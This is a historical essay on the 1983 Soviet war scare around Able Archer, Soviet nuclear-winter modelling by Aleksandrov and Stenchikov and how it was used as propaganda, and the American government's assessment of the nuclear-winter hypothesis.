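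His advisers' reports also conflicted. Jones recounts that in December 1983 Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, forwarded an American academic's warning that Soviet officials were "literally obsessed by fear of war". In January Matlock wrote that the Soviet leadership was very nervous about the military balance in five to ten years, but not overly nervous about an immediate clash.

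### The 1990 review and the deleted records

Gordievsky escaped to Britain in July 1985 and gave a fuller account, with KGB documents. That month American analysts considered whether Moscow had planted its secret orders for Western spies to find. They strongly doubted it, since the KGB could not have controlled when the orders leaked or which parts. This is good evidence against the idea that the whole scare was staged for foreigners. By 1988 one estimate accepted that RYaN had come from high-level political concern, but few officials could read that estimate. Other analysts still maintained that the ageing leaders had not believed in a surprise attack.

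Perroots's memorandum prompted the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate. Its staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. In its 94-page report of February 1990, the Board had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, though it was less sure how worried they had been. It also thought some Soviet forces had been preparing to preempt or counter a NATO strike.

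The Board objected mainly to the analysts' method. It wanted them to set out each plausible explanation, estimate its likelihood, and ask what would happen if Washington wrongly rejected it. Suppose an analyst in 1984 saw only a 20 per cent chance that the Soviet fear was genuine. Reassuring Moscow would still have been the better policy if ignoring a real fear would have done more than four times as much damage as reassuring a government that was bluffing. This is a good argument for taking the fear seriously, but it does not help establish whether the fear was real.

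The Board also found that the United States government might have added to Soviet fears. According to the FBI, some double agents under American control had given the Soviets material that could suggest the United States intended to strike first. This material may have reached RYaN officers, who were looking for such evidence.

The review's evidence was one-sided. The Board had some KGB papers from Gordievsky, but The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* notes that the Board interviewed no current or former Soviet officials.

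In February 2021 the State Department printed Perroots's memorandum, the CIA's reply and the record of McFarlane's recollections in its official history of American diplomacy. In 2025 it republished the volume without these documents, which had filled 15 pages. This was the first known case of the department removing declassified records from a published volume. Courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original Perroots memorandum, on the ground that the agency had not been properly involved in its disclosure. On 14 November 2025 the National Security Archive published copies of the removed pages.

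Although the deletion is no evidence that the documents were wrong, they do not settle the argument. The department's own historians wrote in the deleted pages that the reason for the Soviet response "remains unclear". In their reply to Perroots, the CIA officials suggested that Andropov might have had the KGB exaggerate the threat to win military support for his rise to power. If so, the KGB was using the fear of war to influence the Soviet leadership as well as the West.

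### The case against a near miss

Miles argues that Able Archer did not bring the world close to nuclear war. Mark Kramer and Vojtech Mastny, who have also worked with Eastern bloc records, agree. Most versions of the near-miss story go back to Gordievsky, and writers who rely on it have used few Soviet or East European documents.

East German officers knew NATO's exercise script in advance. They wrote that the escalation to nuclear war served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's actual view of the international situation. Their report's title names a different NATO exercise, but Miles says the report also covers Able Archer. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about Able Archer. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. General Batenin of the Soviet General Staff recalled that Soviet listeners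 monitored NATO's nuclear communications hourly and believed they would recognise a real order to fire.

The behaviour of the top leaders is stronger evidence that they did not fear an attack during Able Archer. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner, but when it met after Able Archer, on 15 and 24 November, it dealt mainly with domestic business. On the 24th its members agreed not to shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. Andropov was too ill to attend meetings, but his guards remembered no emergency visits to his sickbed. Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said the exercise had never come to the Politburo's attention. According to Miles, the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just when the exercise scenario reached the use of nuclear weapons. Officers who thought the exercise was hiding an attack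 would have had good reason to stay on alert.

Kramer's explanation for Gordievsky's telegram is that KGB sources passed on the kind of rumours a nuclear exercise would naturally produce, and Gordievsky mistook them for the leadership's judgement. This fits the rule that stations had to report alarming information whether they believed it or not.

Miles's other evidence is less convincing. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported an American missile launch. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed it, and the General Staff agreed. Miles infers that Soviet officers did not expect an attack, but he also notes that they had little confidence in their technology, which would explain the decision equally well. He suggests that the air alert was partly meant to remind Washington of Soviet readiness. But Perroots reported that Soviet commanders had ordered the halt in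 flying secretly, and a government trying to impress NATO would have wanted NATO to notice.

The retired officials who denied there had been a scare also had some reason to do so. General Danilevich, for example, remembered great tension in 1983 but insisted nobody had expected a strike. The KGB's central archives remain closed. One Soviet document from the time suggests the fear was real. In February 1984 a colonel wrote in the General Staff's confidential journal that it had been difficult to tell NATO's 1983 exercises from real preparations for a large attack. He was writing for other Soviet officers rather than Western voters, although he was also repeating what the defence minister had said in public.

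### What is settled and what is still in dispute

Historians agree that RYaN existed and that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on an unusual alert. No one has produced evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first in November 1983, and the Politburo's records make it very unlikely. Historians still dispute whether the air commanders and KGB headquarters thought an attack was possible or were taking a precaution they expected not to need. The orders behind the alert might settle this, but no historian has published them.

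The May 1984 estimate looks better now than it did to the Board in 1990. It was probably right that the top Soviet leaders did not expect war within weeks, and Andropov's remarks to Mielke support its conclusion that Moscow's deeper worry was American superiority. But it was much too confident, and its emphasis on propaganda gave Reagan little reason to think an exercise could go wrong.

The Washington Post revealed Gordievsky's story in August 1986 and reported that many Western specialists saw both real fear in Moscow and a decision to exploit it through propaganda. That reading still fits the evidence best. The KGB's secret orders are hard to explain if the fear was invented, and the public alarm was loudest while Moscow was trying to stop NATO from deploying its missiles. By the spring of 1984, with the first missiles in place, American analysts noticed that the public alarm had begun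 to fade.

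## Soviet research on nuclear winter and its public use, 1983–1986

By the spring of 1984, as Soviet talk of an imminent American attack was fading, Soviet scientists were touring the world to warn that a nuclear winter would freeze the continents and starve people in countries that no bomb had hit. Outsiders could check this warning better than most Soviet statements about war, because American scientists had published the idea first and other scientists could question the numbers used in the computer forecasts.

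### From burning cities to failed harvests

The flash from a nuclear explosion can set fire to buildings kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings and breaking gas lines. The amount of smoke depends on what burns. Cities contain much more wood, plastic, asphalt and fuel than a missile base in open country, so an attack on cities would affect the climate far more than an equally large attack on missile silos.

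The height of the smoke matters as much as the amount. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling remove most smoke within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has almost no rain and little vertical mixing, so smoke there can stay for years. Ordinary fires seldom send much smoke that high, but a firestorm might. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) explain in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* that an intense fire in light winds can form a single column of rising hot air that draws in wind from all sides. Black smoke also absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and lifts the smoke further.

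Smoke that stays aloft spreads around the hemisphere within weeks and dims the sun. Physicists express the dimming as an optical depth, τ, where the share of direct sunlight that gets through is e^−τ. An optical depth of 0.02 lets through 98 per cent of that light, and a depth of 3 lets through only 5 per cent. Both values were within the range of reasonable assumptions about smoke and dust, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984). Scientists who agreed about the physics could therefore predict anything from a faint haze to near-darkness.

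A rough calculation shows why some of them expected darkness. Two hundred million tons of smoke, spread evenly over half of the Northern Hemisphere, comes to about 1.6 grams above each square metre of ground, enough to absorb more than 99 per cent of the sunlight.

The ground constantly loses heat to space, and sunlight normally replaces it. Fine smoke blocks incoming sunlight much better than outgoing heat, so the ground beneath it cools. Land cools within days, but oceans cool far more slowly because they store so much heat. Their warmth would keep coasts milder but could also cause violent storms where warm sea met cold land. Harvests could fail well before the ground froze, because a sudden cold spell in the growing season can kill a crop.

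### Crutzen and Birks, then TTAPS

In 1982 the Swedish journal *Ambio* asked scientists to work out the aftermath of an imagined nuclear war in which 5,742 megatons exploded, equal to about 5.7 billion tons of TNT. Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist in West Germany, and John Birks, a chemist at the University of Colorado, pointed out that earlier studies had overlooked the smoke from burning cities, forests and oil fields. They estimated that the smoke would cut noon sunlight at the ground to half or less of its normal level, and possibly to less than a hundredth, but they did not calculate how cold it would get.

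*Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983) became known as TTAPS, from the initials of Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. The study grew out of research on Martian dust storms and volcanic eruptions. Sagan (1983) recalled in a magazine article, also titled *Nuclear Winter*, that the group's calculations of volcanic cooling had agreed well with measurements. This was a good reason to trust their method, but volcanoes usually cool the Earth by only a fraction of a degree, and they produce dust rather than soot.

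In the TTAPS base case, the two sides exploded 10,400 weapons totaling 5,000 megatons, about a fifth of it on cities and industry. The fires produced 225 million tons of smoke. For wars of several thousand megatons, the study found that average light could fall to a few per cent of normal and that land temperatures could fall from an average of about 13°C to between −15 and −25°C. In the base case, the land stayed below freezing for about three months.

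The study also modeled smaller wars. A 100-megaton attack on cities alone still caused severe cooling, though the scientists had assumed different amounts of smoke for that case. A 3,000-megaton attack that avoided cities had milder effects.

The TTAPS model had one dimension, height, and represented the whole planet as a single column of air over land, with no winds, oceans or seasons. The scientists called their results "necessarily imprecise". Sagan nevertheless announced them in *Parade*, a mass-circulation Sunday magazine, almost eight weeks before *Science* published the paper. Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter* notes that Turco had coined the phrase "nuclear winter". Soviet officials therefore did not have to invent the hypothesis or its name, contrary to a later story about the KGB.

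### The Soviet model

The main Soviet study came from the Computing Centre of the Academy of Sciences in Moscow, where Vladimir Aleksandrov ran the climate laboratory. He had worked on the physics of gases until 1976, when his superiors moved him to climate research. In 1978 he spent two weeks at Oregon State University, studying a fairly simple model of the global atmosphere that Larry Gates and Michael Schlesinger had refined, and then seven months at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. Revkin found in *The Curious Case of Vladimir Alexandrov*, a 1986 magazine investigation, that Aleksandrov used the Colorado centre's supercomputers for more than 120 hours under supervision.

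Aleksandrov took home two versions of an American general circulation model. Such a model divides the atmosphere into boxes by latitude, longitude and height, and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. He simplified the model to run on slower Soviet computers. Because it was three-dimensional, he could use it to study whether winds and warm oceans would keep the continents from freezing, which he could not do with the TTAPS model.

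In April 1983 about 100 scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to review the TTAPS results. Revkin writes that Aleksandrov was there, but the CIA lists only one Soviet scientist, the atmospheric physicist Georgy Golitsyn. By August, Aleksandrov and his colleague Georgy Stenchikov had a report ready in English, and Aleksandrov presented it at a conference on nuclear war in Erice, Sicily. The American analysts thought such work would normally have taken years in the Soviet Union.

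Simulating one year took 40 hours on a BESM-6, a Soviet mainframe. Aleksandrov wrote that an American Cray-1 would need about eight minutes for a similar calculation, which would make it about 300 times as fast. (Revkin gives 48 hours for the BESM-6 and six minutes for the Cray-1.) The slow computer probably affected the quality of the science, because a team that waits nearly two days for each answer cannot easily try many assumptions. The CIA's analysts complained that the Soviet scientists had not tested how much their results depended on their assumptions.

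The table compares the Soviet result with Western ones.

| Study | Dimensions | Smoke | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | One | 225 million tons in the base case | About 28–38°C over land |
| Aleksandrov and Stenchikov, 1983 | Three | Equivalent to about 700 million tons | About 40°C over the United States |
| Western models that allowed for oceans, by late 1984 | Two or three | Various | Around 10°C |
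| Western models, by 1988 | Three | Various | Up to 15–30°C in some regions, for days to weeks in summer |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because some are averages and others describe the worst-affected regions. But the Soviet result stands out because the Soviet scientists reported at least as much cooling as TTAPS did, even though adding oceans should have made the cooling milder, as it did in the Western models.

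### Why the Soviet result was so cold

The CIA traced most of the difference to the inputs Aleksandrov and Stenchikov had chosen for the model. They said they were using the worst case from TTAPS, a war of 10,000 megatons, which most researchers considered unrealistic. They then treated dust as smoke, although dust mainly scatters sunlight and lets some reach the ground, while smoke absorbs it. They also assumed that the mixture absorbed all incoming light, when 50 to 70 per cent would have been more reasonable. Together these choices had about the same effect as 700 million tons of smoke.

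Once a smoke cloud blocks nearly all the sunlight, more smoke adds little to the darkness but makes it last longer, so tripling the smoke does not triple the cooling. If half the smoke fell out each month, a cloud of 700 million tons would take about seven weeks longer than one of 225 million tons to thin to the same level, and the land would keep losing heat in the meantime.

In 1984 the Soviet team improved the model by letting winds carry the smoke, which had previously stayed in place as an even layer. But the team still assumed too much smoke, and the new version predicted even greater cold.

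The CIA was less fair to the Soviet scientists about rain. The scientists argued that hot smoke would stabilise the air and suppress rainfall, so less smoke would wash out. CIA analysts listed this argument as one of the ways Soviet scientists dismissed anything that might weaken the effect. But by 1988, according to the journal Environment, Western models showed that heated smoke could push the lower boundary of the stratosphere down by several kilometres, leaving more of the smoke above the clouds that might otherwise remove it.

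Scientists and politicians often described the Soviet work as independent confirmation of TTAPS. Alexander Tarko, who worked on ecological forecasts at the Computing Centre, still describes it that way. In *About the History and Modeling of Nuclear Winter*, he recalls Senator Edward Kennedy saying that the agreement between American and Soviet scientists gave the results more credibility. The agreement was some evidence for the hypothesis, because the Soviet model was the first to test it in three dimensions, and the continents still froze. But the smoke estimates and the original model came from the Americans. If the Americans had overestimated how much soot a burning city produces, the Soviet scientists would have repeated the mistake.

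### Velikhov's campaign

Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, was the main promoter of this research in Moscow. He was also in charge of Soviet efforts to build supercomputers, which gave him another reason to favour a subject that needed better computers and regular contact with American laboratories. In May 1983 a conference in Moscow set up the Committee of Soviet Scientists in Defence of Peace and Against Nuclear War, with Velikhov as chairman. The committee's declared purposes included giving the public and political leaders accurate scientific information about the dangers of the arms race.

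The CIA listed 21 meetings between April 1983 and November 1984 at which Soviet scientists discussed nuclear winter. Some were scientific workshops, and others were peace conferences, including one that the World Peace Council sponsored in Vienna. At some meetings in the Soviet Union, the hosts had drafted the final report before their foreign guests arrived.

Aleksandrov was the campaign's best speaker. He was charming, spoke good English and had many American friends. On 8 December 1983 he and Velikhov took part in a forum that Kennedy held in the Senate Caucus Room. According to the CIA, Aleksandrov also testified before a congressional subcommittee. In January 1984 he joined Sagan and other scientists at the Vatican to draft a report on nuclear winter for the Pope.

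His public claims went far beyond his calculations. In April 1984 he wrote in a bulletin of the Soviet press agency Novosti that even a war of 100 megatons would bring either "the disappearance of the human race" or its decline to below a prehistoric level. In August, Nikita Moiseev, the deputy director of the Computing Centre, wrote that 100 to 150 megatons would ensure "the end of life on earth". A hundred megatons was less than 1 per cent of the two superpowers' arsenals.

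These claims started from a real result. TTAPS had found severe cooling in its 100-megaton case, and Aleksandrov had simulated a similar case. Tarko reports that Aleksandrov's simulation produced almost as much cold as a war of 10,000 megatons, but for only two or three months. A freeze of that length could destroy a year's harvest across much of the world. It would not follow that every human being would die, let alone every living thing, and the climate model could not be used to calculate this because it did not include living things. Tarko writes that such a war would destroy a significant percentage of life on Earth, which is still a very strong claim but much weaker than Moiseev's.

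The 100-megaton claim was useful to Moscow. If such a small war would end humanity, NATO could not credibly threaten to use a few nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion, and new American missiles were pointless. The same argument applied to most of the Soviet arsenal, but the Soviet media did not discuss this.

Soviet citizens heard much less about nuclear winter than foreigners did. From August to October 1984, Soviet broadcasts and press releases for foreign audiences mentioned it about once a week. The Soviet scientist Tarko remembers only brief notes in the main Soviet newspapers, taken from Western sources, and no popular book for Soviet readers. The CIA found somewhat more coverage at home, and a newspaper in Soviet Kirgizia carried Moiseev's article, but CIA analysts also thought the subject had a low profile in the Soviet Union. This is good evidence that Moscow was using the warning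 to influence foreigners. But as with the physicists' article that the leadership suppressed in 1954, a government that really feared nuclear war could also have had reasons not to frighten its own people.

The Soviet government also did little to find out whether the warning was true. Soviet scientists were interested in burning experiments, but higher authorities apparently refused to allow joint ones. The Soviet side also did not take up proposals to run the Soviet and American models with the same inputs, which would have quickly shown how much of the difference in their results came from the smoke inputs. Officials may have refused out of habitual secrecy, but a government that seriously believed its country might freeze would have had good reason to make an exception.

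Soviet leaders at least heard about the research. Velikhov said he had personally briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who was chief of the General Staff until September 1984. Velikhov had an interest in sounding influential, but his account fits General Danilevich's later recollection that "the scientists" had given the General Staff a scare, though most officers distrusted it.

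### What the Soviet scientists thought

Some of the sharpest criticism of Aleksandrov came from other Soviet scientists. Mikhail Budyko, a leading climatologist, pointed out that small changes in a model's parameters could greatly change its results. He thought researchers were duplicating one another's work too much, and wanted more independent methods and fuller documentation before anyone presented results at a conference. Kirill Kondratyev, a specialist in atmospheric particles, said Aleksandrov and like-minded colleagues had drawn conclusions far beyond what their limited work could justify.

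Neither man denied that nuclear war would affect the climate. Kondratyev expected cooling from the nitrogen oxides that nuclear explosions create in the air. He estimated that the tests of the 1950s and early 1960s might have cooled the Earth by about 0.3°C. Scaling this up to a 10,000-megaton war gave him a fall of about 10°C before counting any smoke or dust, which is a very long extrapolation from a small and uncertain effect. There was also some professional rivalry. Budyko belonged to the state weather service, which had far more experience of climate research than the Computing Centre but had not managed to obtain an American model.

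Golitsyn, who worked at the Academy's Institute of Atmospheric Physics, and Alexander Ginzburg compared a nuclear war with natural events that had similar effects on the atmosphere. Golitsyn concluded that a large war could seriously change the climate. His conclusion is in one way better evidence than Aleksandrov's, because he did not reach it by running a borrowed American model, though Tarko dismisses such studies as much less detailed than Aleksandrov's.

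Moiseev wanted to model the whole biosphere (all life on Earth and its environment) long before anyone had heard of nuclear winter. Rindzevičiūtė's *Soviet Policy Sciences and Earth System Governmentality* describes how he used the nuclear winter simulation to argue that governing the global environment was a practical task for scientists. It also reports that he came from a noble family and disliked the Communist Party, although he had joined it during the war. His father had died in prison under Stalin. Moiseev's warnings served his own programme as well as the state's campaign, and he may have exaggerated to advance that programme. Tarko recalls that Moiseev was shocked when Aleksandrov first showed him a graph of the falling temperatures, shortly before a symposium in Helsinki in September 1983.

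Aleksandrov seems to have sincerely believed in the danger and been willing to overstate it. Michael MacCracken, an American climate modeller who knew him well, sensed that he intensely wanted peace and believed that publicising nuclear winter might push the superpowers to disarm. According to the CIA, Soviet scientists privately acknowledged errors in the work but kept presenting the severe results in public. Meanwhile, Western estimates became milder, and some scientists began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". An American colleague told Revkin that Aleksandrov's results were at the "extreme fringe", but that he had begun to moderate them under pressure from other scientists.

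Stenchikov's later career is the best evidence that the scientific interest was real. He continued the work after 1985 and later moved to the United States. In 2007 he, the American climatologist Alan Robock and others published new studies that again predicted serious cooling after a nuclear war. The Soviet Union had dissolved 16 years earlier, so he was no longer under pressure to serve its propaganda.

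### Aleksandrov's disappearance

In late March 1985 Aleksandrov flew to Spain to address a conference in Córdoba of local authorities that had declared themselves nuclear-free. The organisers told Revkin that he drank heavily and gave a short, disappointing talk. On 31 March two drivers took him back to Madrid, to the Soviet embassy. Witnesses disagreed about what happened there. Hotel staff said he left a nearby hotel at about eleven that night. There has been no confirmed sighting of him since, and his fate is unknown.

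The Soviet embassy did not formally ask the Spanish authorities to look for him until 17 July, the day after *The New York Times* reported that he was missing. In early 1986 his wife and mother wrote to Kennedy to ask for help.

The campaign lost its best-known speaker when he disappeared, but the research continued. In March 1988, about 40 Soviet scientists, including Velikhov, Golitsyn, Stenchikov and Kondratyev, took part in a Moscow workshop on the effects of nuclear war held by the international Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment. In Environment, MacCracken and Robock wrote that Aleksandrov had contributed significantly to the scientific consensus that came out of the committee's work. Their tribute was also a message to a missing friend, but both men knew the research well.

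### What scientists think now

In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and the other three TTAPS scientists reviewed their theory and concluded that the many corrections since 1983 had largely cancelled one another out. Research then slowed until 2007, when Robock, Stenchikov and others modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They found that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, about 1.5 megatons in all, could cool the planet by more than one degree for several years. Scouras and colleagues report that most later studies of such a war also found global effects, but one from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, found almost none. In the Los Alamos simulation, little soot reached the stratosphere.

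The most thorough recent review is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress ordered. It assessed existing research without new modelling, and its assignment excluded radioactive fallout. It found that the uncertainties are greatest about the fires and their smoke, and about how human societies would respond. Scientists still know too little about what would burn in a modern city, how much soot it would produce and how high the soot would rise. The inputs that made Aleksandrov's forecast so extreme also concerned the fires and smoke.

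The committee also noted that many older studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, an assumption that no longer fits the world's arsenals. The largest of its four scenarios uses 2,000 warheads. The committee recommended that research groups run different models on the same inputs and compare the results, much as Western scientists had proposed to their Soviet colleagues in the 1980s.

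According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the UN General Assembly set up an independent panel of 21 scientists in December 2024 and expects its report in 2027. Unlike the American committee, the panel will also consider radiation.

Soviet scientists had good reason to fear what a large nuclear war would do to the climate. If many cities burned and much of the soot reached the stratosphere, the cold could ruin harvests in countries far from the fighting. By 1988 researchers thought that the climatic and economic effects of a major war could put most of the world's population at risk of starvation. Later work on small nuclear wars makes it plausible that detonating 100 megatons on cities would seriously cool the Earth. But nothing in the research supports the Soviet claim that such an attack would end human life. Scientists still cannot say with confidence how cold even a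 much larger war would make the planet.

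## How the American and British governments discounted nuclear winter

In the 1980s American officials had to decide whether Soviet research on nuclear winter was sound, whether Moscow was using it as propaganda, and whether a nuclear war would freeze the continents. They gathered good evidence about the research and the propaganda. Some then acted as though that evidence had also answered the question about the climate.

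### What the intelligence agencies knew about Soviet beliefs

In December 1984 analysts from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Energy Department finished *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, the secret assessment that criticised Aleksandrov's model for exaggerating the smoke. They wanted to find out what Soviet leaders thought of the hypothesis and how far they were exploiting it. Most of their information came from scientists and diplomats, and some came from foreign news reports and a Soviet scientist who had recently defected.

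The analysts concluded that there was "a wide difference" between what Soviet officials said publicly about nuclear winter and what they believed privately, but admitted that they did not know the leaders' "private, personal perceptions". These statements are consistent only if the private beliefs were those of the scientists. The analysts' evidence was that Soviet scientists had privately acknowledged errors and uncertainties that they left out in public. This is good evidence that the scientists were exaggerating, but we can infer very little from it about what the Politburo believed.

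The analysts reasoned that Soviet leaders had probably been briefed and so had essentially the same scientific information as American leaders. They inferred that the Soviet leaders expected a nuclear war to bring cold and darkness to some regions but not to end life on Earth. This is a reasonable guess, but Velikhov, who said he had briefed the leaders, was the campaign's main promoter and may have given them the worst case.

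The Soviet leaders also had more reason to worry than the Americans. The analysts noted that prevailing winds would carry smoke from the United States and Europe to the Soviet Union sooner than Soviet smoke would reach America. Soviet farms were concentrated in fewer regions and grew less varied crops. If the hypothesis was right, a massive Soviet first strike could be suicidal even if nearly all the explosions were on American soil.

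Soviet officials had a motive to disbelieve the hypothesis because it conflicted with their war plans. The analysts expected them to demand "exceptionally high standards of scientific proof", which research probably could not meet.

### The signs of real concern

The most useful part of the assessment is a list of signs that might show Soviet leaders had begun to take nuclear winter seriously. The analysts thought larger civil defence food stocks might be an early sign. Soviet planners had prepared for survivors to shelter from fallout for about 30 days, but a nuclear winter would require them to plan for about a year. The analysts would also have taken notice if the state weather service became more involved, or if senior officials approved experiments with large fires. In weapons policy, they suggested watching for smaller warheads, greater accuracy and a preference for targets that would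 not burn easily.

A food stockpile is the best of these signs because it would have been expensive. The Soviet Union was already importing grain, and a government that only wanted to alarm Western voters would hardly have stored a year's supply for about 275 million people. But a government planning to fight and survive a nuclear war might also have stockpiled food, and one that thought survival hopeless might not have bothered. Smaller and more accurate warheads would have revealed even less, since both sides were already developing them for military reasons.

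The analysts did not expect the research to change Soviet weapons policy. One reason they gave was that Soviet leaders saw no response to nuclear winter in American strategic programmes. Americans were concluding that Moscow could not really believe the warning because it kept building the weapons, and an observer in Moscow could have concluded the same about Washington.

### Goure's two studies

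Leon Goure, an American specialist on Soviet civil defence, wrote *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (1985) for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the part of the Pentagon that studied the effects of nuclear weapons. He examined the Soviet campaign using published material and conversations with Soviet scientists at the Erice conference of August 1983, and found that they had not independently confirmed the TTAPS results.

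Goure's best evidence was that the Soviets didn't provide data when asked. In November 1983 Sagan asked Soviet scientists for measurements of debris from their old atmospheric tests and of smoke from large fires, and for their view of how a nuclear war might be fought. They sent nothing. In 1976 about 275 fires had burned almost simultaneously around Chita in Siberia, so there had been plenty of smoke to measure. Secrecy could explain why Moscow withheld the test data and the war scenarios, but it explains the missing data on forest fires much less well.

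Goure also had direct evidence that the Party was using the scientists. In May 1983 Boris Ponomarev, whose International Department ran the front organisations, made clear in a speech that scientists' main task in discussing the consequences of nuclear war was political.

Goure's argument that Soviet leaders did not believe in nuclear winter is weaker. He pointed out that the Soviet Union kept strengthening its forces and civil defence. In March 1984, for example, the president of the Academy of Sciences, Anatoly Aleksandrov, warned that a nuclear war might make the world uninhabitable, and in the same speech told Soviet scientists to develop better defence technology. Goure treated this as a sign of insincerity, but someone who dreaded nuclear war and thought military strength prevented it would have said the same thing. A year later, the American defence secretary made much the same argument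 as Aleksandrov.

*An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (Goure 1986) describes a case in which Soviet science diverged from Soviet propaganda. In 1985 Stenchikov, who had built the original Soviet model with Aleksandrov, and P. Carl, of the East German Academy of Sciences, reduced the optical depth of the smoke from 7 to 2.2. This raised the share of direct sunlight passing through the smoke from less than 0.1 per cent to about 11 per cent, so the new calculation predicted milder cooling.

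The two men published the correction in English, where their foreign critics could read it. According to Goure, all other Soviet writing on nuclear winter continued to use the uncorrected 1983 results. Stenchikov's willingness to correct his own work suggests that he cared whether it was right, while the people running the campaign apparently did not, or at least preferred the more frightening number.

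### What American laboratories had found

American weapons scientists began studying nuclear winter before most of the public had heard of it. On 15 August 1983, four months before *Science* published the TTAPS study, a team at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California completed an internal report, *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange* (Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues, 1983). The team modelled a war in which about 6,300 warheads with a total yield of 5,300 megatons hit military bases, industrial centres and important cities. They assumed that the fires would produce about 208 million tons of smoke, 150 million from cities and most of the rest from forests.

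The scientists found that the smoke could cut the visible light reaching the ground in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 per cent or more and cool continental land by up to 30°C. In their two-dimensional model, northern land cooled by an average of 5 to 10°C within 10 to 15 days, with much larger falls possible far from the sea. They warned that their estimate of the amount of smoke could be wrong by a factor of more than ten. They had also assumed that rain and wind would remove smoke as they do in the normal atmosphere, an assumption they called "clearly not valid".

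Tarter and colleagues, who unlike Aleksandrov had no Soviet campaign to support, said their results agreed qualitatively with TTAPS. The agreement was not fully independent, because they had used the TTAPS smoke estimates. But they had reviewed those estimates and lowered several of them, and they still found serious cooling.

The laboratory barred staff from distributing the report or citing it outside the laboratory, but Michael MacCracken, one of the project leaders, presented similar preliminary estimates at Erice later that month. *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (Burr 2024) traces how the government's own research developed. In February 1984 the Defense Nuclear Agency, which had at first been reluctant to fund a large study, used the phrase "atmospheric trauma" in a briefing and saw "serious potential for severe consequences". In May 1985 MacCracken reported that three-dimensional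 simulations with 150 million tons of smoke showed sharp temperature drops in several regions, but not the long deep freeze that TTAPS had predicted.

Edward Teller, the physicist who had founded Livermore and was promoting missile defence, wanted to refute TTAPS or at least weaken it. Yet he acknowledged in a 1984 critique in *Nature* that "the possibility of nuclear winter has not been excluded".

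Reagan accepted the possibility too. In February 1984 he told Neil Kinnock, the leader of Britain's Labour Party, that a nuclear winter was "theoretically possible". A year later he recalled the 1815 eruption of the Indonesian volcano Tambora, which had cooled the Earth and caused famines, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do "if one volcano can do that". He had no technical basis for judging how much soot a burning city would produce, but neither of these passing remarks suggests that he thought the hypothesis was a Soviet invention.

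### Weinberger and Sagan draw opposite conclusions

Congress ordered the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to review the science and explain what it meant for American nuclear policy. He replied in March 1985 with a 17-page report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985). He accepted that a major nuclear war might cool at least the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, but wrote that nobody could predict by how much or for how long, "even in gross terms".

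Weinberger supported this with a study of fires outside cities by two contractors, R. D. Small and B. W. Bush, who had estimated 30 times less smoke than TTAPS in July and almost 300 times less in January. The difference shows how uncertain the estimates were, but forests were not the main danger. In the Livermore scenario, they produced little more than a quarter of the smoke.

Weinberger concluded that the possibility of a climatic disaster made it even more important to prevent nuclear war, and that existing policy was "fundamentally sound". He argued that the United States was already preventing war through deterrence, which required modern weapons, and was seeking arms reductions. It was also replacing large warheads with smaller, more accurate ones, and had cut the total yield of its stockpile by nearly a factor of four in about 20 years. SDI, Reagan's missile defence programme, might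 one day destroy Soviet warheads before they exploded. Weinberger thought that even a single layer of defence might protect the climate better than any reductions Moscow was likely to accept soon. He opposed a nuclear freeze because it would stop the United States from replacing its dirtier weapons.

Sagan (1983) drew the opposite conclusion, arguing in *Foreign Affairs* that governments had to cut the world's arsenals below the level that could conceivably cause the catastrophe. According to the CIA, he suggested that this threshold might lie between 500 and 2,000 warheads, depending on their yields and targets. An attacker that exceeded it would destroy itself even if the victim never fired back. Large arsenals would then add danger without adding a usable threat, and promising to use them only in retaliation would not make them safe.

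Weinberger was right that uncertainty about the climate did not remove the need to deter an attack. He also had good reason to doubt that fear of nuclear winter alone would restrain Moscow, since Washington could not be confident that Soviet leaders expected one. His case for SDI is much less convincing. If the Soviet Union launched 5,000 megatons and a defence stopped 90 per cent of them, the remaining 500 megatons would be five times the 100-megaton attack on cities that TTAPS had linked to severe cooling. SDI would prevent a nuclear winter only if the threshold for one was fairly high or the defence was nearly perfect, and by Weinberger's own account nobody knew where the threshold was.

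He also relied on the American policy of not targeting civilians. This would have reduced the smoke, but many military and industrial targets were in or near cities, and fires would have spread beyond them. Livermore's planners included urban centres in their scenario for this kind of reason, as they were trying to represent a plausible war.

Sagan's argument also had a weakness. The CIA's analysts pointed out that the climate would probably worsen steadily as smoke increased, with no sharp threshold, and that the choice of targets mattered as much as the number of warheads. A government with only a few hundred warheads might aim them at cities, because it would have too few to destroy the enemy's forces. Moderate cuts might therefore have done little to protect the climate. Very deep cuts would have done more, but each side would then have needed a reliable way to check that the other was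 not hiding warheads.

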